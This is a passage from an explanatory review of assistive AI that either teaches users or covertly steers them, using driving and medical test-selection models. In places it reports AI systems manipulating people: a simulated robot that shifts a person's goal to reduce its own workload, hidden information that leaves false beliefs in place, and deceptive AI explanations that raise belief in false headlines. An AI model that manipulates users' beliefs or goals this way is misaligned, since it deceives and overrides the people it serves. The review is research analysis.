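A *linear-quadratic approximation* makes the problem manageable. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state x and the action u, and that the penalty for error and effort is quadratic:

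x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t, reward = −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu).

Under these assumptions, doubling a command doubles its effect, and being twice as far from the target is four times as bad. The best action is u = −Kx, where K comes from solving one matrix equation. In the driver's case, x is the excess speed and B is the effect of one unit of pressure. If pressing the pedal takes no effort, K is 1/B. A driver who believes B is 1 presses 6 units, and one who knows it is 0.6 presses 10. The program assumes that real actions follow a bell curve centred on this ideal. It can then calculate how a small change to f would alter the probability of every recorded action, and improve f step by step. Tian and colleagues represent f with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, so they do not have to assume that people follow Bayes' rule.

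Once it has f, the robot can plan ahead for the person's beliefs as well as for its own movements. Its reward for teaching is

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖².

The first term penalizes the gap between the person's belief θ and the truth θ*. The second penalizes the gap between the robot's movement u and the movement the person commanded, u_H. The robot therefore interferes only when doing so corrects the belief enough to justify departing from the command. Exaggeration is often the quickest way to correct a belief. If the car briefly weakened the brakes on an empty track, so that each unit of pressure took off only 0.36, the driver who corrects five eighths of the error would move from a belief of 1 to the true value of 0.6 in one stop. Zhu's exaggerated readings work the same way.

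In simulations, the robot corrected learners' beliefs faster than unaided practice did, and it usually stopped interfering once those beliefs were accurate. The exception was a learner who ignored small errors. This learner's beliefs stayed slightly wrong, so the robot kept interfering.

Another simulation suggests that an assistant may start to change people's minds without being told to. A person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and the robot was rewarded only for completing the task with little intervention. A robot that accounted for people changing their minds pushed harder at first, which changed the person's goal and left less work for later. One that treated the person's goal as fixed pushed too weakly and eventually obeyed.

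### The robot-arm study

Tian and colleagues then tried the method on people, who guided a robotic arm around a diamond-shaped path by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software made the arm drift consistently in one direction, and participants had to learn to counteract this. The data for f came from recordings of 12 people practising without help. In the test, ten others each controlled one arm programmed to teach and another, with a different drift, that simply followed their commands. They made three attempts of about a minute with each arm, and the order varied.

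The teaching arm began by exaggerating its drift. People gave commands significantly closer to the ideal with this arm than with the arm that obeyed (p = 0.001), but they did not report that it was easier to control or that they understood it better. Lunar Lander players, by contrast, reported a better understanding with help that wasn't meant to teach them. Users' impressions therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether an assistant has taught them anything.

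The measure compares the person's own commands with the ideal, not the arm's actual movements, so the robot couldn't improve the score just by steering well. But the robot was still adjusting the arm's movements while it collected these scores, and Tian and colleagues describe no later test without those adjustments. They also compared the robot's teaching with no teaching, so the study doesn't show whether it worked better than telling participants "this arm drifts to the left" would have.

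### Changing the incentives or the planner

People also choose badly because they look only at the next step. One research programme has tried both steering and teaching as remedies. Lieder and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, steered by adding points to people's choices. If r is the immediate reward and V is the long-run value of a state, a choice that leads from s to s′ earns

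r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a driver loses 1 in time by keeping a long gap but reaches a state worth 10, and gains 1 by closing up but reaches a state worth 4. With no discounting, the present state is worth 9, the value of the better option. Keeping the gap then earns 0 points and closing up earns −4, so a driver who thinks only about the next few seconds will make the choice that is best in the long run.

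In four experiments, people with this kind of help made better decisions faster, procrastinated less and wasted less time on unimportant tasks. These gains came while people had the help, so they don't show that anyone looked further ahead after the points were removed, or in tasks that had none.

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve People's Planning Strategies*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2022) tried teaching people to plan better. Their program worked out a good planning strategy, taking into account the effort of thinking, and gave people feedback on how they planned as they practised. In the main task, immediate rewards revealed little about later ones, so it was best to look at the distant outcomes first. Practice with this tutor improved decisions more than conventional training did. The benefit carried over to a harder task and persisted over time, a kind of evidence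 that most studies of machine-selected lessons lack.

A lesson can also be a single sentence. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had people manage a virtual kitchen, and used a program to compare the players' recorded decisions with the best possible ones and pick a short tip that addressed the most important difference. Players given these tips did significantly better than players given tips chosen by more intuitive methods. They also combined the tips with their own experience to discover good strategies the tips hadn't mentioned. Similarly, a driver told to double their following distance in rain might work out that worn tyres call for even more.

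### How often the optimised lesson wins

Random examples are a weak baseline, because no competent teacher would choose them. Ross and Andreas also used this baseline in their test with human learners. Only a few studies compare an optimised lesson with something a sensible person might have done instead.

The optimised lesson was clearly better in four of seven such comparisons: the eye scans, the far clumps of lines, the planning tutor and the kitchen tips. It did about as well as random but well-explained images for butterflies, and worse than such images for Chinese characters until the researchers repaired it. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, human teachers did better than the model-generated examples. This is a modest record, especially as researchers were usually testing their own methods.

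The losses, like the wins, depended on how well the program modelled the learner. The far clumps worked because the program had a realistic model of human memory, and the Chinese characters improved after it started using people's judgements of similarity. If a car has little information about how its driver learns, a plain explanation and a few clear examples will probably teach the driver better.

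## Whether the cost of teaching is repaid

The earlier rule for when to teach depends on c, the loss from a lesson today, and b, the gain from it each time afterwards. Noti and colleagues model a program that decides which medical tests a doctor sees, and they derive both quantities from the doctor's own mistakes.

### The doctor's three tests

The doctor estimates the risk of infection in one case after another. The true risk is a baseline plus a weighted sum of test results, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, and the program knows the true weights. The doctor uses weights of their own, h₁, h₂ and so on, and treats any test they haven't seen as average. The results are independent of one another and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the doctor has the baseline right, the expected squared error is

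Σ aᵢ² over the hidden tests + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown.

Hiding a test loses the information in it, while showing it lets in the doctor's mistake about its weight. Noti and colleagues work through an example with three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Doctor's weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Error if hidden | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Error if shown | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0025 |

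Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so badly that seeing the result does more harm than good. For a single diagnosis, a test helps only if the doctor's weight has the right sign and is less than double the true one. The program should therefore show tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. This is steering, because the doctor still believes that test 1 deserves a weight of 0.8. A program that ignored the doctor's beliefs would show all three tests and produce an error of 0.2525, which is worse than the error of 0.14 with no tests.

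Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the program shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first diagnosis and zero from then on. If it keeps showing only tests 2 and 3, the doctor learns the weight of test 3, but the error never falls below 0.09 because test 1 stays hidden.

| Diagnoses so far | Total error, tests 2 and 3 | Total error, all three tests |
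|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0925 | 0.2525 |
| 2 | 0.1825 | 0.2525 |
| 3 | 0.2725 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.9025 | 0.2525 |

Teaching has the lower total error from the third diagnosis on. Over an endless series with patience δ, steering's total error is 0.0925 + 0.09δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds teaching's 0.2525 when δ is above 0.64. The earlier rule gives the same threshold with c = 0.16 and b = 0.09. Noti and colleagues point out that δ can also stand for the chance that the doctor will use the program again. At 0.64, the average doctor makes 2.8 diagnoses with it, so teaching can lead to less total error even when doctors use the program only a few times.

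Few doctors will learn a test's weight from one use, though. If each use leaves a fixed fraction of the doctor's error in place, their formula gives these break-even points for test 1:

| Error left after each use | Patience needed | Teaching is ahead from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 3rd diagnosis |
| Half | 0.70 | 4th diagnosis |
| Three quarters | 0.80 | 7th diagnosis |
| Nine tenths | 0.90 | 14th diagnosis |

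Limiting the number of tests also increases the downside of teaching, because showing a test the doctor misreads means leaving out one they understand. If the program can show only two tests and the doctor learns from a single use, the program should replace test 3 with test 1 only when its patience is above 0.68.

### Why the program never changes its mind

Noti and colleagues prove that starting with familiar tests and bringing in the difficult one later is never better than making one selection at the start and keeping it. Suppose a program shows selection B for nine diagnoses and then switches to A. The doctor has to go through the same learning period with A whenever it begins, so if the switch is worthwhile at the tenth diagnosis, it would have been more worthwhile at the ninth, unless the ninth use of B was valuable enough to justify the delay. In that case, the doctor is better at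 using B after the ninth use, so a tenth is worth at least as much, as is every later use. Each use of a test makes the next use more valuable, and a program that divides its time between two selections wastes some of the doctor's progress.

This result makes the best selection easy to find. The program works out each test's value over the whole series,

aᵢ²/(1 − δ) − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² Σ δᵗφ(t),

where φ(t) is the fraction of the squared error that remains after t uses. It then ranks the tests and shows those with the highest values, up to the limit, leaving out any with a negative value.

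Two more theorems describe how the choice of tests changes. As patience rises, the program chooses more informative tests, and above some level of patience it always chooses the most informative ones the limit allows. For a given level of patience, a faster learner sees tests at least as informative as a slower learner does. If two doctors make the same steps of progress in a different order, the one who takes the largest steps first is the better one to teach.

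Oddly, a program that gives enough weight to future diagnoses makes the same selection as the naive program that ignored the doctor's beliefs. The naive program does badly on the first diagnosis but teaches the doctor well, though it wasn't designed to. An assistant that is expected to work with someone for years may therefore need to know much less about their mistakes than one that will help them only twice.

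### When a hidden belief still does harm

Hiding test 1 works as steering because the doctor's false belief about it then has no effect. This requires the tests to be independent. In practice, a doctor who sees a worrying chest X-ray will guess that the oxygen reading is poor too, and act on that guess. Guan and colleagues extend the model to doctors who guess missing results this way.

Suppose the program can show one test per case. An X-ray has a true weight of 1, and the doctor knows this. A blood marker has a true weight of 0, but the doctor thinks a high reading is a good sign and gives it a weight of −1. The two results have a correlation of 0.5. When the X-ray reads 2, the doctor assumes the marker is at 1, finds this reassuring, and estimates a risk of 1 above the baseline instead of 2. If the program always shows the X-ray, the average squared error stays at 0.25 per diagnosis, because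 the doctor never sees the marker and so never learns that its true weight is 0.

The program could show the marker once. That diagnosis has an error of 1.75, because the doctor misreads the marker and has to guess the X-ray. If one use is enough to learn the marker's weight, every later diagnosis based on the X-ray is perfect. By the eighth diagnosis, showing the marker once has led to less total error than always showing the X-ray. At a patience of 0.99, the total error is 1.75 if the program shows the marker once and 25 if it always shows the X-ray, and the ratio grows without limit as patience approaches 1. Always showing the marker would be even worse. Guan and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that, whenever any tests are correlated, there are cases in which even the best fixed selection is arbitrarily bad.

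They also calculate exactly how much correlation it takes to make a fixed selection the wrong choice in a simple case. Two tests matter equally, the doctor starts by giving both of them no weight, and each use of a test divides the remaining error in its weight by k. The program can show one test at a time. It should always show the same test if the correlation is below

√((1 − δ)/(1 − δ/k²)),

and should alternate between the two if the correlation is higher. For δ = 0.9 and k = 2, the threshold is about 0.36. For δ = 0.99 it is only 0.12, so a program that cares about the distant future should alternate even when the tests are barely related.

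With a correlation of 0.5 and true weights of 1, a program that sticks to one test ends up with an error of 1 per diagnosis, and one that alternates ends up with 0.75. But if k = 2, switching tests at the second diagnosis raises the doctor's error on that diagnosis by 0.56, because the doctor has already begun to learn the first test and knows nothing about the second.

The alternation in this example goes on forever only because the two tests are equally good. Guan and colleagues prove that when one selection is better than the rest, the best policy varies the tests for a limited time and then settles on a fixed selection. They call this *explore-then-commit*, a term from research on gamblers who try several slot machines before picking one. A gambler explores to learn which machine pays best, whereas the program already has the equivalent information about the tests and varies them only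 so that the doctor can learn it. The program stops varying them once the doctor has so little left to learn that doing so again would lose more than it gained.

In simulations with two tests, stronger correlation made this teaching phase longer. When each use of a test removed about 5% of the doctor's error and patience was 0.99, the program varied the tests for 49 diagnoses in one case with a correlation of 0.6, and for more than 150 with a correlation of 0.99. The best policy had 93% of the total error of the best fixed selection at a correlation of 0.5, and 53% at 0.99. Fixed selections also compared worse when doctors learned faster, because there was more to gain from showing them something new.

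The best policy is much harder to find when tests are correlated. Ranking the tests one by one no longer works, because the value of seeing one depends on which others the doctor sees and has seen. Guan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a policy as close to the best as one likes. With 25 tests and room for five, the program has 53,130 full selections to consider at every diagnosis. In small simulations, however, planning 120 diagnoses ahead and then repeating the last selection gave at least 99% of the performance of a plan for 600, with at most 4% of the computing time.

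The case for teaching is stronger when the hidden information correlates with something the user can still observe. A car might hide its readout of tyre grip because the driver overreacts to it, but the driver will still guess the grip from the rain on the windscreen and act on that guess. Steering by hiding information works best when the false belief concerns something the person wouldn't otherwise think about.

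### Explaining a plan or following the expected one

The programs in both models can teach only by letting the doctor practise on real cases. They cannot tell the doctor that test 1 deserves a weight of 0.3. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) considers a robot that can explain directly, and assigns a penalty to the explanation.

The main example is a robot in a collapsed building. A commander outside has the old map and expects the robot to take a certain route, but rubble now blocks it and fallen walls have opened a new one. The robot could clear some rubble and take a path close to the expected one. This is *explicable planning*, a form of steering in which the robot chooses a plan that makes sense under the person's existing beliefs. Or it could take the new route and correct the commander's map, which is called *model reconciliation*.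 The robot corrects just enough of the person's beliefs for its plan to look like the best one.

The two can be combined. In the building, the plan that involves clearing rubble still requires one correction, because the commander doesn't know that the expected route is blocked. The new route requires three. An algorithm called MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm) looks for the plan and explanation that minimize

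number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan).

The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be the best available according to the person's corrected beliefs. When α is zero, the robot chooses the plan that takes the least explaining. When α is large, it follows its own best plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

MEGA starts from the person's current beliefs and tries corrections, first one at a time and then in combination. For each corrected set of beliefs, it works out which plan the person would expect and what that plan would really cost. One search covers every value of α, but it can be slow. In two standard planning problems, the search took at most 45 seconds when the person was wrong about two things, and up to 93 minutes when they were wrong about ten.

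The averages from Chakraborti and colleagues' experiment can serve as a small worked case:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost of plan | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the person expects | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| The robot's best | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot should do what the person expects if α is below about 0.13, compromise if α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain its best plan if α is above 0.5. The compromise is attractive here because a single correction removes most of the extra cost.

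MEGA evaluates one task at a time, so it undervalues explanations that the person will remember. Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot will make the same journey repeatedly. It has to give the corrections only once, but without them it must take the longer route every time. For a single journey, it should do what the commander expects. For two, three or four, it should compromise, and for six or more it should explain its best plan in full. Repetition has the same effect here as patience does in the doctor's case.

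### How people responded to the robot's plans

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these plans on 27 people who played the part of the commander. Each person saw 12 maps and judged whether the route marked on each was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The experimenters also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible.

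Players asked for explanations much less often when the route was the one they would have expected. But they asked about as often when it was a compromise as when it was the robot's best plan, probably because both looked wrong on the old map. Compromises therefore shortened the explanations but did not reduce the need for them. If the burden is mostly having to stop and listen at all, the robot would do better to explain everything or nothing. The evidence for this is thin, since players saw compromises in only 25 cases and expected routes in 40.

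About a third of the time, players asked for an explanation even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the cautious play that the scoring encouraged and to the effort of working out the best route. The players seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked for explanations readily and one that didn't, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone. The results show how often people wanted explanations, but not whether an explanation of one map made anyone better at judging the next.

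The same three researchers later revised the method. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that MEGA can miss the combination of plan and explanation with the lowest total cost. The revised method treats each explanation as a step in the plan, with its own cost. In one example, an ordinary move has a cost of 10. When an explanation has a cost of 1, the robot takes its best route and explains two changes to the map. When an explanation has a cost of 100, the robot goes through a door that the commander believes is locked, and explains only one change. It doesn't have to mention the door, because the commander sees it open. The car that suggests a firm stop on an empty wet road works the same way, since the stop itself corrects the driver's belief.

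### Effort, boredom, forgetting and leaving

None of these models includes the effort of learning. The doctor's only loss is the error in the diagnosis, and the robot's explanations carry the same penalty per correction whether they are obvious or baffling. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) suggest in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the penalty for an explanation should ideally include how hard it is for the user to understand. For example, if the doctor would rate the effort of learning to read test 1 as equal to an error of 0.25, the patience needed rises from 0.64 to 0.82.

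Both medical models also leave out boredom. The doctor's progress depends only on how many times they have used a test, so the fortieth use teaches as much as the learning curve predicts even if the doctor has stopped paying attention. Guan and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to records of how people actually learn. Until someone does, the break-even points depend on an assumed speed of learning, and changing that speed can move them from the third diagnosis to the fourteenth.

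People also forget. Suppose the doctor learns test 1 after one use but has a probability f of slipping back to the old weight before the next case. Showing the test is worthwhile only if δ(1 − f) is above 0.64. With a 20% chance of forgetting, the patience needed rises to 0.8. This matters more for drivers than for doctors, because it doesn't rain every day. If a car has a patience of 0.95 per trip and it rains on every fifth trip, its patience between one wet trip and the next is only 0.77. If the driver also has a 20% chance of forgetting in between, the product is 0.62. With the same losses and gains as in the doctor's example, the lesson would not be worth giving.

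Discounting accounts for users who leave only if they leave at a constant rate, whatever the program does. A real doctor might give up on a program because the first diagnosis went badly. Suppose patience is 0.8 and a doctor who gives up goes back to working without tests, with an error of 0.14 each time. Teaching has a total error of 0.25 if the doctor stays and 0.81 if they leave after the first case, while steering has a total error of 0.45. Steering is therefore better if the lesson has more than about a 36% chance of driving the doctor away.

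The model also omits a drawback of steering. Its doctor never works without the program, but a real doctor will eventually order test 1 on their own and misread it. Hiding the test therefore only postpones the mistake, with a loss of 0.09 on every diagnosis until then.

Finally, adding up errors across diagnoses treats patients as interchangeable. The first patient bears the risk of the doctor's errors while learning, but later patients get the benefit. A hospital could avoid this by letting the doctor practise on past cases with known outcomes. The problem is smaller for the driver, who both takes the lesson and benefits from it. On an empty road, a misjudged stop only wastes a little time and wears the tyres slightly.

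## What happens when the assistant misjudges the person or the world

The break-even points for the doctor assume that the program has accurate information about the true weights of the tests, the weights the doctor uses and how fast the doctor learns. A real assistant has to estimate these and will get some of them wrong. Teaching and steering rely on different estimates, so they fail in different ways.

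### Telling a false belief from an unusual goal

A driver who regularly starts to brake 35 metres from the stop line may believe the car needs 30 metres to stop and want a 5-metre margin. Or the driver may know it needs 50 metres and like to stop 15 metres past the line, a margin of −15 metres. Only the sum of the believed stopping distance and the margin affects where the driver brakes, so the assistant can't tell these explanations apart by observing more stops of the same kind.

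Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the general problem is worse. They separate what a person wants, the reward function, from the *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and do whatever the person did. Even if a car could predict its driver perfectly, the driver's behavior alone wouldn't be enough to infer what the driver wanted.

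Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the silly ones either. For any sensible explanation, there is another about equally simple in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans backwards. A driver who wants to avoid accidents and usually manages it behaves just like one who wants to crash and usually fails. An assistant therefore has to start with some assumptions about what people want or how they reason that it can't get from watching them.

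Given such assumptions, it helps to watch people in varied conditions. Suppose the same driver, at half the speed, starts to brake 12.5 metres from the line. If the car assumes that the driver knows braking distance grows with the square of speed and always keeps the same margin, then b + m = 35 and b/4 + m = 12.5, where b is the believed distance at the higher speed and m is the margin. The car concludes that the driver believes 30 metres and keeps a margin of 5. But if the car assumes the driver thinks distance grows in proportion to speed, the second equation becomes b/2 + m = 12.5, and the car concludes that the driver believes 45 metres and likes to stop 10 metres past the line.

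Both explanations fit the two observations perfectly, but they predict different behavior at other speeds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that when we infer what people want, a wrong assumption about their beliefs can fit everything they have done and still mispredict what they do when conditions change. Defaults cause a similar problem. A driver who accepts the motorway route four times out of five may prefer motorways, or may just press whatever the screen highlights. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), collecting more choices of this kind can't distinguish these explanations.

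This ambiguity is a bigger problem for steering than for plain teaching. A car that brakes early overrules any driver who wanted to stop past the line, whereas telling that driver "the car needs 50 metres" only wastes a few seconds. Telling the driver also helps the car infer which explanation is right, because a driver who was merely mistaken should then brake earlier. This test is imperfect because drivers may not believe the figure, or may keep braking late out of habit.

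### Mistaken beliefs in human feedback

Many AI systems learn what people want from feedback, such as which of two plans a person prefers. The usual methods assume that people know what each plan would lead to. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, IJCAI 2026) reports a randomized trial on how 211 people's feedback changed with their beliefs.

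Participants helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across a grid with cliffs. The grid was drawn as either grass or ice. Some participants then read that the ground was stable, and others that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The goal stayed the same. Nobody saw the elf move, so participants couldn't check what they had read. They rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a different shape, and placing obstacles to force a new plan.

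Compared with the warning, the reassuring text moved feedback towards the direct routes by about one standard deviation in both landscapes. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that changes in people's beliefs about slipping account for 56% of this shift on grass and 33% on ice. The rest may come from people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, or from beliefs that a single five-point rating did not capture. The relationship between belief and feedback did not differ significantly across the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of preferences would not solve the problem.

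An assistant that learns from such feedback can mistake a false belief for a goal. If people take a longer route because they wrongly think the edge is slippery, the assistant may infer that they prefer longer routes and keep steering them that way even after it learns the edge is safe. Shaheen and colleagues add that cautious users may never let a machine try the route that would prove them wrong. However, their experiment used drastic instructions in a simple game, and real misconceptions are often subtler.

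### Two miscorrected drivers

An assistant can also infer a belief correctly and miss a later change in it. Suppose a car drives itself up to junctions, and the driver sets how far from the line it should start to brake. The car needs 50 metres to stop, but the driver believes it needs 30 and sets 35. The car has inferred the mistake, so it adds 20 metres, starts braking at 55 and stops 5 metres short of the line, as the driver wanted. Then the driver learns the true distance in a hire car and changes the setting to 55. The car still adds 20 metres, so it starts braking at 75 and stops 20 metres short of where the driver wanted.

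The driver will almost certainly notice this, and the easiest fix is to put the setting back to 35. The stops are then right again, but 35 is also exactly what the car would predict from someone who still believes the 30 metre figure, so the workaround gives the car new evidence for its error.

A teacher's error is harder to see. In the Gaussian lesson, the single reading of 70 metres moves the driver's belief from 30 to 50 only if the driver gives the old belief as much weight as the reading. If the driver is less sure than the car assumed, with a prior variance four times as large, the old belief gets only a quarter of that weight and the lesson moves the driver's belief to (0.25 × 30 + 70)/1.25 = 62 metres. The table gives the driver's final belief, in metres, after this lesson and two longer ones.

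| Driver's prior variance | One reading of 70 | Four readings averaging 55 | Four readings averaging 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of what the car assumed | 38 | 42.5 | 40 |
| As the car assumed | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Four times what the car assumed | 62 | 53.5 | 48.8 |

The shortest lesson is the most sensitive to a wrong learner model. After four exaggerated readings, the driver's final estimate is within 8 metres of the truth in every case, whereas after four ordinary ones it is always too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

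Later experience can correct some of this. After four ordinary stops of 50 metres, the driver who believed the stopping distance was 62 metres is within 3 metres of the truth. The stubborn driver who believed it was 38 metres still believes it is about 43 after the same four stops, and may not get the chance to make them safely.

### Users who adapt to the help

Users often react to help by changing what they do, as in the example of resetting the dial. Reddy and colleagues' lander method assumes that the user's internal model stays fixed, and much other work on shared control assumes that people give the same commands with or without help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people steer a very fast ball around a screen to pop bubbles. In one version, players had full control. In another, the ball followed the average of the player's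 command and the program's. In a third, the program moved the ball by itself and used the key presses only to guess which bubble the player was aiming for.

People popped more bubbles when the program helped more, but they also played differently. With averaged control, many aimed at a general area and left the fine movements to the program. When the program had full control, ten of the 24 people said they pressed keys more or less at random. The program still treated those key presses as evidence of what they wanted.

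In a second experiment, 30 passers-by used a robotic arm to pick up a cup of sweets while the "assistance" pulled the arm towards places where there was no cup. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. The 16 who had struggled most then got a slower arm and a weaker pull, and succeeded 95% of the time. Aronson and Short had no group without the interference, so they couldn't measure how much it hurt performance. But the study shows that people can overcome help aimed at the wrong goal if they can see it going wrong and have time to respond, though a driver whose car brakes too late on a wet road may not have that time.

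Drivers also decide which advice to follow. In a simulator study, *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), one driver ignored every suggestion to go faster than 20 mph, and another sped up on the system's advice only after checking the distance to the car ahead. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) argues that designs based on assumptions about users become circular, because users adapt to every change in the design. It recommends treating the help as part of the machine that the person operates. On that view, predictable help may be better than help that keeps adjusting to the person.

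### Wrong about the world

Suppose a faulty sensor makes a car calculate that it can stop in 40 metres on a wet road, when it needs 50. If the car brakes for a driver who wants to stop 5 metres before the line, it starts braking 45 metres away and stops 5 metres past the line. If it tells the driver the 40-metre figure instead, the driver will still rely on that figure in the next car. A manufacturer can correct the steering strategy in every car with one software update, but if it has taught thousands of drivers the wrong distance, it has to reach and persuade them all again.

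Steering, however, leaves nobody able to notice the fault. A driver who knows about the 50 metres will be alarmed when the car waits until 45, but one who still believes the figure is 30 will think the car is being cautious.

People can also keep making an assistant's errors after they stop using it, even when nobody meant to teach them anything. In experiments by Vicente and Matute (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 2023), people did a simulated diagnosis task with recommendations from a biased AI and later repeated its errors when working alone.

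*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, tested whether warnings help. Students sorted invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, a rule people can apply well without help. Those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow and absorb its errors than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. But in another experiment in the study, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people without it.

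Explanations are a natural way to teach, but they can make false information more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an AI that mislabelled news headlines increased people's belief in the false ones, and the increase was almost 50% larger when the AI gave a misleading explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI suggested a wrong answer after people had chosen the right one. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time.

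Some teaching errors are easy to catch. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines AI feedback on statistics exams, gives the example of a student who writes €0.30 instead of 30 cents and is told the answer is wrong. Most students should notice the AI's mistake, and might even learn from it. According to the paper, convincing explanations that introduce wrong concepts unnoticed are more worrying.

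People's ability to catch an assistant's errors depends heavily on whether they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%.

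Both strategies have a problem when the assistant misjudges the person or the world. A driver finds out promptly when a stop is too long, but a doctor learns little from any one patient about how much weight to give a test. Secret steering can also make the feedback misleading. Lessons are safest when the evidence comes from the world rather than from the assistant. If the car with the faulty sensor suggests a firm stop on an empty wet road, the driver will still feel that the stop takes 50 metres.

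### How much error the test-selection models tolerate

The doctor in the test-selection models learns in this safer way, from how cases turn out, not from the program's estimates, but errors in those estimates can still lead the program to choose the wrong tests. Noti and colleagues calculate how far off each estimate can be before the choice changes. For a single diagnosis, the program should hide test 1, because the doctor's weight of 0.8 is more than double the true weight of 0.3. It will wrongly show the test if it underestimates the doctor's weight by more than 0.2 or overestimates the true weight by more than 0.1. Either mistake adds 0.16 to the error of the diagnosis.

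Test 3 is a closer call, with a true weight of 0.1 and a doctor's weight of 0.15. The program will wrongly hide it if it underestimates the true weight by only 0.025, but this adds just 0.0075 to the error. In general, mistakes are more likely on close calls but add less error. In both examples, the program can tolerate a larger error in its estimate of the doctor's weight than of the true weight. Noti and colleagues find that the opposite can hold when the doctor's weight has the wrong sign.

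The effect of misjudging how fast the doctor learns is proportional to the square of the doctor's initial mistake, so it is 100 times as large for test 1 as for test 3. For example, if the program's patience is 0.75 and it assumes the doctor will learn test 1 after one use, it will choose to teach. If each use actually leaves three quarters of the doctor's mistake, the total error will be 0.44, compared with 0.36 if the program had steered.

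Guan and colleagues simulated such errors for two tests with a correlation of 0.8. They gave the program one wrong input at a time, let it plan, and compared the resulting total error with the lowest possible. When the input was off by 50%, performance fell by 1.5% for the doctor's learning speed, 9.4% for the correlation used to calculate errors, and 19.0% for the rule by which the doctor guesses missing results. The 19.0% drop corresponds to about 23% more error. When inputs were off by 10%, performance fell by at most 1.6%. This is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated example, and a real program would probably have several inputs wrong at once. Guan and colleagues also didn't vary the program's estimate of the tests' true weights, which is the one of the two estimates where errors matter more for test 1.

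### Losing the assistant

An assistant may also disappear without warning because of a fault, a cancelled subscription or a change of car. If that happens, a doctor who has only seen tests 2 and 3 will have an error of 0.25 on the first diagnosis with all three tests, while a doctor who has learned all three will have no error.

Real people who get help with a task may become worse at doing it without help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that an AI helped people judge whether information was true, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over four weeks. The design of the help can affect how much people learn. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), 60 people practised in a driving simulator, and assistance designed to support learning improved their unassisted skill up to seven times as much as ordinary shared control did.

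### Allowing for several kinds of learner

An assistant can limit the damage from a wrong learner model by considering several. Reddy and colleagues describe earlier work in which Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from a list of candidates and used them to personalize hints. The car with the dial could do the same. Suppose it gives a 90% probability to "the driver still believes 30 metres" and 10% to "the driver has learned the truth", and the driver then changes the setting from 35 to 55. If a driver with the old belief would do this one time in 100, and one who has learned the truth would do it half the time, the probability that the driver has learned rises to about 85% (0.05/0.059). A car that considered only the old belief would have to conclude that the driver now likes to stop 25 metres short of the line.

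For the Gaussian lesson, the car could choose a reading that works reasonably well for all three drivers in the table. If they are equally likely, the reading with the smallest average squared error is about 62 metres instead of 70. The gain is small, and the most stubborn driver ends up slightly further from the truth. The car would do better to show the reading of 70 and then ask the driver for an estimate. It could tell from an answer of 38, 50 or 62 which driver it has. Three more readings of 70 would bring the stubborn one to 50.

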